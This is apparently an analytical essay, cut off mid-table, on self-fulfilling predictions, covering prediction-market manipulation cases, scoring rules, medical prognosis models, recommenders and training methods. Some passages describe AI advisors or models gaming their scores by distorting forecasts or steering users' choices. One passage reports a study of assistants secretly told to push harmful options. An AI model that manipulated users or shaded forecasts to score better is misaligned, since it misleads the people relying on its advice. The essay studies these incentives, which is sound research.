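In February 2026, traders on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, could bet on whether George Santos, a former US congressman, would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. According to the CFTC's findings, as described in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), Santos began buying "Yes" contracts on February 12. On February 22 he asked his followers on X which suit he should wear to the speech, the price of "Yes" rose, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "No". During the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, the price of "No" rose, and he sold again.

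The speech was twelve days after his first trade and about a day after he started buying "No". He lost little by missing it, and he made about $17,500. He later agreed to hand over that profit and pay the CFTC an equal penalty. Kalshi banned him for life and imposed its own penalty of $71,356, according to *‘I bet on myself. Literally’* (Neumeister, 2026).

Santos sold both positions instead of waiting for the contract to pay out, so his profit came from changing what other traders believed about his plans. He would have made money on "Yes" whether or not he went. The findings don't establish that he missed the speech in order to win. But traders reacted to his posts because he controlled the outcome, so he could profit from that control before he used it. Akin Gump notes that if one of Santos's staff had secretly traded on the same travel plans, it could have been an insider trading case.

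The Coinbase case took even less effort, only a few seconds and no money. At the end of the company's earnings call on October 30, 2025, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been watching a prediction market on which words would come up. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3", as DL News reports in *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*. Traders had bet about $84,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). It is unclear whether Armstrong or anyone else at Coinbase had a bet, and the company says its rules forbid it. If nobody did, the market influenced its own outcome without anyone manipulating it for profit, since Armstrong had no other apparent reason to recite the list.

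Contracts that resolve soon are often about something small, which can make them easier to influence. One sentence from Coinbase's chief executive decided contracts about what he would say that afternoon, but it couldn't have decided whether the company's revenue would rise over the next year.

Whether influencing an outcome is profitable depends on the size of the bet and on what the outcome is otherwise worth to the person who controls it. Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026), in *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation*, imagine a basketball player whose team pays him $50,000 for scoring at least 20 points. He also buys a contract that pays if he scores fewer. He does better by scoring fewer than 20 only if his net gain from the contract exceeds $50,000. Someone else could also own the contract and pay him to fall short.

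### Altering the record

Most contracts name the source that will be used to decide whether the event happened. In November 2025, Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15. According to Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the contract would pay if any part of a particular intersection was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance, the contract paid out, and the advance disappeared from the map by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the largest possible profit at 33,000%, so some winners had paid about a third of a cent for each $1 they received.

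The evidence that someone made the edit to win a bet is circumstantial. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the edit was unauthorized but doesn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft reports, from one unnamed source, that the institute fired a staff member, but nobody has shown that he placed a bet. The timing is also uncertain. The institute dates the edit to the night of November 15–16 in US Eastern time, while 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the advance by the morning of November 15.

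Under the contract's terms, a later loss of the intersection wouldn't count, so a false advance only had to stay on the map until the contract resolved. The rule is reasonable for a real battle, in which a town can change hands twice.

Forecasts can't affect the weather, but people can affect the instruments that measure it. Polymarket settled bets on the daily high in Paris with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 15, 2026, the sensor's reading peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall, then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet. No other station nearby recorded the spike, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The French weather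 service complained to the police, but both reports describe tampering only as a suspicion.

This contract was easy to influence because only the day's highest temperature reading counted, so a few minutes of heat were enough. If the contract had used the 24-hour average, an extra five degrees for 12 minutes would have raised the result by only 0.04°C.

People can also try to change the record after the event is over. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. More than $14 million had been bet on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026), he describes emails asking him to write that the missile had been intercepted, followed by threats to his life and family. One sender claimed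 to face a $900,000 loss. Another bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Fabian refused and went to the police. This account comes from Fabian, but the Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The contract covered a single day, but the threats were still arriving six days later. A dispute over the record can therefore extend a contract's horizon well beyond the day it covers.

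### Influencing the ruling

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes how Polymarket settles results through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, between two hours and two days. Challengers dispute about 1.5% of proposals. In those cases, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote over the next 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

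In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Between March 24 and 25, the price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the two countries had reached no agreement. Polymarket had said that it was too early to resolve the contract, but token holders voted to resolve it as "Yes". The Block reports that users accused a large token holder of swinging the vote to win a bet, but the accusation remains unproven. Polymarket refused refunds, saying that this "wasn't a market failure".

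A proposer's bond was only $750, according to CoinDesk (2025), while a buyer at the earlier price stood to receive $1 for every 9 cents spent. The main obstacle to a false ruling is the cost of winning the vote. UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. This protects less against someone who already owns a large share of the tokens, especially if few others vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) identifies concentrated voting power and low participation as risks.

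The penalty for a wrong vote can also lead people to vote for a false answer. The vote determines which answer counts as correct, so voters in the minority lose tokens. A voter who expects "Yes" to win is safer voting "Yes", even if the event didn't happen. If enough voters reason this way, the expectation is self-fulfilling, and either answer can win. The operator can still overturn the result, as Polymarket did in 2024 with a UMA ruling on a contract about a cryptocurrency linked to Barron Trump.

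*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* proposes that language models handle cases too ambiguous for simple automation and pass the hardest ones to people. This could reduce the power of large token holders, but a model that relied on a false map would still rule incorrectly.

### Many small traders and one large one

A market can also influence an event without any tampering. Voters, donors and journalists see a candidate's odds. If low odds discourage donors, the candidate has less money to campaign with. In experiments by Westwood and colleagues, lopsided forecasts reduced voting, but the experiments didn't show that this would change who wins. A market price p therefore has a response function f(p), just as a newspaper's forecast does.

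Oesterheld and colleagues found that a market of small traders settles near a fixed point, unlike a single score-maximizing forecaster. In the first worked example, a forecast of 85% makes the bank's true chance of failure 74.5%. When the price is 85 cents, a contract is therefore worth only 74.5 cents, so small traders sell. They keep selling until the price reaches 70 cents, where it matches the true chance and nobody gains by trading. Unlike the newspaper's forecaster, a small trader has too little influence on the figure to gain from keeping it at 85%.

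An original extension of the earlier model shows how fast the distortion shrinks. Suppose the published forecast is the average of N forecasters' reports. Each receives the quadratic score for her own report and takes the other reports as given. If they all reason alike, the published forecast is

$$p = p^* + \frac{(\alpha/N)\left(p^*-\tfrac12\right)}{1-\alpha-\alpha/N}.$$

With one forecaster, this reduces to the earlier formula. If p* = 0.7 and α = 0.3, the forecast is 85% with one forecaster, 75.5% with two, 70.9% with ten and 70.1% with a hundred.

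One rich trader can undo this. Suppose she buys a million contracts at 70 cents, then holds the price at 85 cents by buying everything others sell. Her original contracts are now worth 74.5 cents each, a total gain of $45,000. She loses 10.5 cents on each contract she buys at 85 cents, so she comes out ahead if she needs to buy fewer than about 430,000 of them to hold the price.

When f has several fixed points, she may not have to hold the price up. The invented bank-run curve had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so she only has to push the price from 10 cents to slightly over 60. Just above 60, the true chance of a run is higher than the price, so small traders buy and the price climbs to 90 cents without her. Other traders can profit by selling to her while she pushes the price up, but they have little reason to, because the contracts are never overpriced by more than about 5.4 cents.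 This assumes that depositors watch the odds and react at every price along the way.

### Manipulating a price and manipulating an outcome

In 2009, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea gave a well-known reply to worries about manipulation. In their model, someone who pushes a price in the wrong direction gives better-informed traders more to gain by trading against him, which can make the price more accurate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarizes this result, along with findings that other traders in laboratory markets expected biased orders and allowed for them, and that attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly.

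Later work suggests that prices can take longer to recover. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly shocked prices in 817 markets. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a market with a large, biased trader, in which a false price can last for a while when other traders partly follow the market price.

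Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on the manipulator being unable to affect the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the manipulator bids the price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens up to 50 cents. Informed traders who sell to him expect to make 20 cents per contract. But if he then causes the event, they lose 50 cents per contract, and his price was too low. The better their information about the original 30% chance, the more confidently they make the losing trade. Traders who know this can happen have reason to stay away, which leaves fewer of them to correct ordinary mistakes.

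A congressional staffer may bet on a vote that he can help sway. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das, 2014) models a market in which two people can influence the result. One of them trades, and the other might not. Prices reveal what the traders know when the second person is unlikely to trade. If she is likely to trade, the two can coordinate on an outcome, and the price no longer reveals their information.

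Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo asked in 2009 how to reward forecasts without rewarding harmful acts. If a company asks its employees whether a product will ship on time, an employee who has predicted a delay can earn a better score by causing one. Their solution is a proper scoring rule under which an honest forecaster's expected score always rises with the chance of the outcome that the company wants. For example, an employee who states probability p could receive 2p − p² points if the product ships on time and lose p² points if it doesn't. Employees still maximize their expected score by reporting honestly. That score is 0.64 points when the chance of shipping is 80% but only 0.04 when it is 20%, so causing a delay never improves it.

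In the worst case, a company with n forecasters has to pay roughly n times as much with this protection as without it. The company must also know which outcome it wants, and the rule still encourages employees to steer towards that outcome. An ordinary exchange can't use such a rule, because every contract has a buyer and a seller, and one of them always gains if things go badly.

### Money and reputation

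Forecasters on Metaculus mostly compete for points and a public record of accuracy, and Manifold uses play money. Participants on both platforms still have an incentive to influence outcomes, but the amount they can gain is limited. A trader on Kalshi can double what she gains from causing an event by doubling her bet, whereas a forecaster on Metaculus can't put more points on a question she controls. Under the quadratic score used earlier, a forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance expects to lose 0.19, so the most she can save by announcing 100% and then causing the event is 0.19.

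Points are therefore unlikely to motivate anyone to make a sacrifice as large as throwing a basketball game. They could be enough to motivate an act that requires no sacrifice, and Armstrong apparently recited his list for fun. A good forecasting record can also be worth money outside the platform, for instance by helping someone get a job.

The platforms also differ in who decides the result. Metaculus resolves its own questions, whereas on Manifold the user who wrote a question normally resolves it and may also bet on it. That user can change the result simply by ruling dishonestly, so other users have to rely on his reputation for fairness. When real money is at stake, losers have a stronger reason to investigate, as they did after the Myrnohrad and Paris bets. Ledgerwood and colleagues warn that complaints from losers are an unreliable way to detect manipulation, because many people who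 lose a fair bet will also claim that someone rigged it.

Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) is much stricter. It bans anyone with any influence on a contract's outcome from trading that contract, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Read literally, it would stop voters from betting on elections. Kalshi has used the rule against politicians, including Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate who had bet less than $1,000 on her own campaign. In August 2026 it fined her $2,589 and banned her for three years. Her bet gave her one more reason to try to win, which she was already doing, so it was less worrying than a bet on her own defeat would have been, for the same reason as the basketball player's contract.

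### Rules about traders and rules about contracts

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC has said that contracts about the actions of one person or a small group may carry a higher risk of manipulation, but Akin Gump notes that many such contracts remain on sale. The rule doesn't cover Polymarket's overseas exchange, where the Paris weather bet took place, because the CFTC doesn't regulate it.

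The CFTC can also punish the trader. Its case against Santos, its first for manipulation in a prediction market, relied on a general ban on fraud and manipulation. Catching such traders is harder when contracts are short. Investigators usually look for trading that differs from a normal pattern, but Ledgerwood and colleagues point out that a one-off contract with a brief trading period provides little data to establish what is normal. The people who can influence the outcome also change from one contract to the next, so an exchange can't keep a single list of them.

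In January 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig told his staff to draft new rules for these contracts. The commission proposed rules in June for deciding whether a contract is against the public interest. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes the proposed rules as part of a wider CFTC campaign to defend its claim to sole authority over prediction markets.

Macey and Enriques want regulators to focus on which contracts are allowed. They define "corruption-prone event contracts" as those whose payoff depends on events that market participants can materially influence, either directly or through people they have influence over. They want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse to list these contracts, while leaving lawfully informed traders free to trade. They model this on life insurance law, which lets people insure the life of someone whose death would cause them a real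 loss. The law refuses to recognize a policy on a stranger's life because the holder would gain from the death, even if the holder never tries to cause it.

A ban on listing would have prevented the Coinbase bets, whereas Kalshi's rule doesn't apply to a chief executive who never trades. The ban would also work when a bettor secretly pays someone else to act. Deciding how much influence is too much is difficult, because someone can influence almost any event that involves people. Macey and Enriques focus on narrow outcomes that participants can control, which would cover Santos's attendance but probably not a national election. A contract on the temperature in Paris is harder to classify. No trader can change a city's weather, so the contract looks safe if regulators consider only the event, but a trader may be able to tamper with the thermometer.

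## Recommendations that bring about their own success

An advisor can change an outcome just by giving advice, while a trader usually has to do something besides trading, such as missing a speech or tampering with a thermometer. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, thousands of depositors read a forecast and each decides how to respond. But when a person asks which of two options to take and follows the answer, the advice determines the action. Only the chosen option produces a result, so nobody finds out what the other would have done.

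### Two plans to save a bank

Suppose the manager of the troubled bank has time to try only one plan this week. Merging with a larger bank has a 60% chance of keeping hers open, and writing a reassuring letter to depositors has a 10% chance. Her advisor knows these figures, but she doesn't. She asks him how likely each plan is to work and follows the one he gives the higher probability. On Friday she gives him a quadratic score for his forecast about that plan. She can't score his other forecast because she never tried the other plan.

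| Stated chance for the merger | Stated chance for the letter | Plan chosen | True chance of success | Advisor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | Merger | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | Letter | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 65% | Letter | 10% | 0.39 |

If the advisor is honest, his expected loss is 0.24, because the outcome of a plan with a 60% chance of success is hard to predict. If he says that the merger has only a 5% chance, the manager sends the letter instead. The letter will probably fail, as he told her it would, so his expected loss falls to 0.09. His false figure of 5% is never scored, because nobody tries the merger. He could also get her to send the letter by overstating its chances, as in the last row, but this is riskier for him because that forecast would be scored and the letter will probably fail.

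In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest stated chance of success, no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike gives the advisor the right incentives. Such a rule gives an honest advisor a better expected score the further the chosen option's chance of success is from 50%. If every option is more likely to succeed than fail, the best one is also the most predictable, and the advisor has no reason to lie. If every option is more likely to fail, the worst one is the most predictable, and the advisor gains by understating the chances of the better ones so that the worst is chosen.

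Othman and Sandholm found a similar problem when the manager follows market prices instead of a single advisor. A trader can profit by influencing which plan she chooses rather than revealing what he knows. A later section covers remedies, including sometimes choosing at random and rewarding the advisor when the plan works.

The advisor improves its score by 0.15 by lying, about 17 times as much as the newspaper's forecaster gained in the first worked example. A gain that large is also easy to discover by trial and error. By the rough measure used earlier, it would be distinguishable from luck after about three pieces of advice.

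A shorter deadline doesn't help, because the advisor's influence is complete as soon as the manager makes her choice, before any depositor has opened the letter. Every number in the table would be the same even if she could learn within a minute whether a plan had worked. Nobody can score the advisor before the result arrives, because the score depends on the result.

His record would also look excellent. If a hundred managers took the same advice, about ninety letters would fail, as he had predicted. The managers might conclude that troubled banks are hard to save and that they were lucky to have an accurate advisor.

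### When a prognosis decides the treatment

The best-studied examples of this problem come from medicine. A doctor predicts how a patient will do, the prediction affects the treatment, and the treatment affects how the patient does. This can happen even when nobody lies or cares about a score.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients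 it would have helped and gives it to those it doesn't help.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its *discrimination*, which is how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model gave a higher chance of survival to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The appendix to the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues gives a simple formula for two groups of patients, which in this case is

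$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac12\Bigl[P(\text{slow tumour}\mid\text{survived}) + P(\text{fast tumour}\mid\text{died})\Bigr].$$

The example has no survival figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 60% of the slow group still survive that long, but only 20% of the fast group do.

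| | Predicted survival, fast group | Actual survival, fast group | Survivors out of 200 | AUC | Average quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Model in use | 40% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Model retrained on new patients | 20% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model scores better on both measures. Withholding treatment from the fast group has widened the survival gap between the groups, which makes it easier to predict who will survive.

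Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. They assume that patients fall into two groups and that the mix of patients doesn't change. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment doesn't make it less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall when doctors start using the model. The model still does harm if the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it. This is true however well the model predicted outcomes in the hospital's old records, so a good result there doesn't rule out harm.

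The harm would show up in a check of *calibration*, which compares forecasts with actual survival rates. In the example, only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Doctors either treat everyone as before or have changed the treatment only where it makes no difference.

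After a failed calibration check, the hospital can still choose the wrong remedy. A common response is to retrain the model on recent patients, as in the last row of the table. The retrained model gives the fast group a 20% chance of survival, doctors continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The forecast is now a fixed point, so later calibration checks will pass.

A falling AUC can be a good sign for the same reason. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 20% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Twenty fewer people have heart attacks, but both groups now have the same risk, so the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might stop using the model.

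The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which doctors treated everyone or no one before a model arrived, which was rarely true in practice. But at least one real situation has the same structure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They argue that the best test of any such model is to give it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then compare how the patients do. They also find that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance, which can't reliably detect this problem.

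Results from patients who had the other treatment can be a poor guide to how this patient would have done on it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, using a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If someone changes the entry for medication to "no", the prediction falls to 11%. This drop probably doesn't mean the drug is harming her. People who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, so the 11% describes people who are healthier than she is.

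Good prognoses can mislead as well. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that forecast would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low. The forecast would have been self-defeating, though the deaths would have revealed the mistake.

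### Life support after cardiac arrest

When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

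In the United States, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest and happens to between 40% and 80% of comatose survivors, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

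A poor prognosis after cardiac arrest can lead doctors to withdraw life support within days. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. When doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, they did so a median of 76 hours after the arrest. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, but a quarter of these withdrawals came within 37 hours. Among patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake up.

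Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths and estimate what would have happened with continued treatment. In 867 of these cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because of the neurological prognosis, and the other 564 patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case, and in 913 cases (64%) at least one thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive.

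That figure counts a case if even one expert saw a 1% chance of recovery, so it is less alarming than it sounds. All the experts agreed on a chance of at least 1% in 227 cases, and on a chance of at least 10% in only 18. These estimates are opinions from people who knew that the patient had died, and experts from the treating hospital were more pessimistic than the others. The disagreement may matter more than the averages, because the prognosis a family heard could depend on who gave it. In almost half of the cases, experts who saw the same evidence disagreed about whether the chance of recovery reached 1%.

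Studies of patients who stay on life support give more direct evidence. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors didn't withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had good outcomes. Single tests were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later had good outcomes had absent eye reflexes, which count as a bad sign. By the end of the second week, the latest test showed this in only 1 of 33. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

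*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports a similar finding from a hospital where some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results. The researchers followed these patients long term and found no unexpected late recoveries.

Both findings suggest that a prognosis based on several bad signs is usually right, and that withdrawing treatment in such cases mostly hastens a death or spares the patient a life without consciousness. They aren't conclusive, because a study with 33 recoveries would have about a 6% chance of finding no errors even if the true error rate were 8%. Goetze and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early, and they acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a self-fulfilling effect. The risk is probably greatest for patients with mixed test results, especially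 when doctors decide in the first few days.

Scoring a prognosis for accuracy would reward doctors for gloomy forecasts, though none of these studies suggests that doctors make them to improve their records. If a patient has a 10% chance of recovery with continued treatment, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic loss of 0.09. A forecast of 0% has a loss of zero if it leads to withdrawal of treatment and the patient dies. A model that learns from hospital records is rewarded in the same way, because a test that prompts withdrawal will appear in those records to predict death very well.

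### What a user sees first

Recommender systems, such as the software that arranges films on a streaming site, get their results much faster than a hospital does. A user clicks within seconds, and the system may receive its score before the session ends. As in the search experiment described earlier, users click on the first item partly because of its position.

A recommender that ranks films by clicks can keep the wrong one at the top, because the top position itself attracts clicks. Suppose that being first doubles a film's clicks. Film A gets clicks from 40% of users when it is first and 20% when it is second, while film B gets 60% and 30%. If the system starts with A first, A gets more clicks than B, 40% to 30%, and stays first, although B would do better in the same position. B could overtake A only if it were more than twice as appealing.

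The system in this example has mistaken the effect of position for appeal, so it isn't steering. A system that accounted for the effect and aimed to maximize clicks would put B first, which most users would also prefer. The bank manager's problem returns if the score rewards accurate predictions instead of clicks. For a film that 2% of users will click on, a prediction of 2% has an expected loss of about 0.02, compared with 0.24 for either A or B. A system that chose films to improve its accuracy would therefore fill the page with films that few users want. Designers can avoid this by having one component predict the clicks and a separate one choose the films.

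Ratings respond to suggestion too. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe an experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave some new comments, chosen at random, a single positive vote. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to vote it up than a comment without the added vote, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, the added vote contained no information about their quality. If a recommender had cast that vote as a prediction that people would like the comment, the later ratings would have seemed to confirm it.

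An AI assistant can argue for an option and answer objections as well as list it first. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral assistant or one with hidden instructions to promote a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 62% of people moved towards harmful options after talking to the basic manipulative assistant, compared with 36% after talking to the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. The experiment shows that one conversation can be long enough to shift people's choices. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants do this, because the decisions were hypothetical and the researchers had told the assistants to manipulate people.

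Many decisions that people discuss with an assistant take months to turn out well or badly. If the assistant's score depends on whether the user accepts its suggestion or rates the conversation highly, the score is set before the user sees the result. A persuasive case for a bad investment can then score as well as a case for a good one. The short deadline makes this problem worse, because a score given a year later would reflect the investment's actual return.

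### When influence is welcome

People sometimes want a prediction to help make itself come true. Suppose a coach tells a runner that she will finish a marathon in under four hours, and the runner trains harder because she believes it, and succeeds. Objecting to the coach's influence on the result would be odd.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave pupils at a school an intelligence test and told teachers that it had identified children who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had chosen about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on the same test than their classmates. Researchers have since argued about how large such effects are. Few parents would object to a teacher expecting more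 of their child, but the teachers had no way to discover that the prediction was baseless, since the children's progress seemed to confirm it.

A good result or an accurate forecast is therefore not enough to justify the influence. A more useful test is whether the person would endorse the option chosen, knowing how the advice influenced the choice and what the alternatives were. The runner would probably be glad that her coach encouraged her. The bank manager would not endorse sending the letter once she learned that the merger had a 60% chance of success. A patient with a fast-growing tumour would not endorse losing a treatment that would have doubled the chance of surviving for six months. The advisor's and the retrained model's forecasts both fail this test, even though they are accurate.

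For Hans the answer is less clear. He might prefer death to a small chance of recovery and a much larger chance of severe disability. If so, he could endorse the withdrawal even though the prognosis helped to cause his death. His doctors can't ask him, so they have to rely on his family and anything he wrote beforehand. They would also have to tell the family how uncertain the prognosis is, because agreeing to withdrawal when the chance of recovery is 10% is different from agreeing when it is zero.

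The timing of the question matters because advice can change what people want as well as what they do. Someone an assistant talked into an investment may sincerely defend it an hour later. It is better to ask before the conversation, or to ask people who have seen the same facts without the persuasion. Asking in advance also helps when revealing the influence would spoil it. For example, a runner may hire a coach knowing that coaches sometimes exaggerate to encourage people, but not want to know which remarks were exaggerated.

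The test covers only the person who receives the advice. The children Rosenthal and Jacobson didn't pick may have lost some of their teachers' attention, and a user happy with the first search result has no reason to think about the shop whose link moved down the page. The test also requires an estimate of how the rejected option would have turned out, and the advisor may be the only one who has it.

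## Which training methods teach a model to steer outcomes

An AI model exaggerates its forecasts to improve its score only if training has shaped it to, whereas a human forecaster can start as soon as they realize that exaggerating helps. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so whether the model exaggerates depends on which answers those adjustments favour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't pick up that behaviour however long it trained. In the bank example with an honest forecast of 70% and α at 0.3, the incentive to print 85% is present whenever readers react before scoring, but only some training methods hide it.

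### Training on past data

Language models start by learning to predict text that already exists. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this to predicting what a camera will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. By the time a model learns from a news story about a bank, the bank has already failed or survived. The model's prediction can't change the story, so f is flat and only accuracy counts.

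A model trained this way may still learn how depositors react to forecasts, because the records include bank runs. But Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the model may never learn to use its own answers to influence anyone, since that would never have improved its training score.

It is uncertain how a model trained to predict will behave once a newspaper prints its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could do anything on inputs unlike its training data. They are still fairly hopeful that it would keep trying to predict, because prediction is a simple goal to learn.

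Even then, the model's belief about the bank depends on the forecast it is about to give, which was not the case with the old records. Treutlein and Hudson treat this as a game between two parts of the model. One part chooses the forecast p that scores best given the current belief q, and the other updates the belief to f(p). Both parts stop changing only at a fixed point. But if the first part accounts for how the second will respond, it chooses the p that maximizes S(p, f(p)), and the model outputs 85%.

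### Updates that treat the outcome as given

Suppose the newspaper's model prints a forecast each Monday for a different bank, all with the same response function, and the developer adjusts the model each Friday. Let y be 1 if the bank failed and 0 if it survived, so the quadratic loss is (p − y)². *Online gradient descent* changes p in the direction that would have reduced this loss, treating y as a fixed number. With a learning rate η (eta), which sets the size of each step, the update is

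$$p_{\text{new}} = p - 2\eta\,(p-y).$$

If p is 85% and η is 0.05, the forecast rises to 86.5% after a failure and falls to 76.5% after a survival. Banks with a printed forecast of 85% fail 74.5% of the time, so the average new forecast is about 84%. In general, the average change is 2η(f(p) − p). The forecast therefore drifts down to 70%, the only point where f(p) = p, although 85% scores better.

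A method that took the forecast's influence into account would use the full derivative of the expected loss:

$$\frac{d}{dp}L(p,f(p)) = 2\,(p-f(p)) + \alpha\,(1-2p).$$

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures what the forecaster gains or loses by changing the bank's chance of failure. The online update includes only the first term, because the training program receives a recorded 0 or 1 and no information about how the forecast affected it. Researchers call this a *stop-gradient*, after the command that makes machine-learning software treat a quantity as constant when calculating derivatives.

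In the table, a negative number raises the forecast and a positive number lowers it.

| Forecast printed | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
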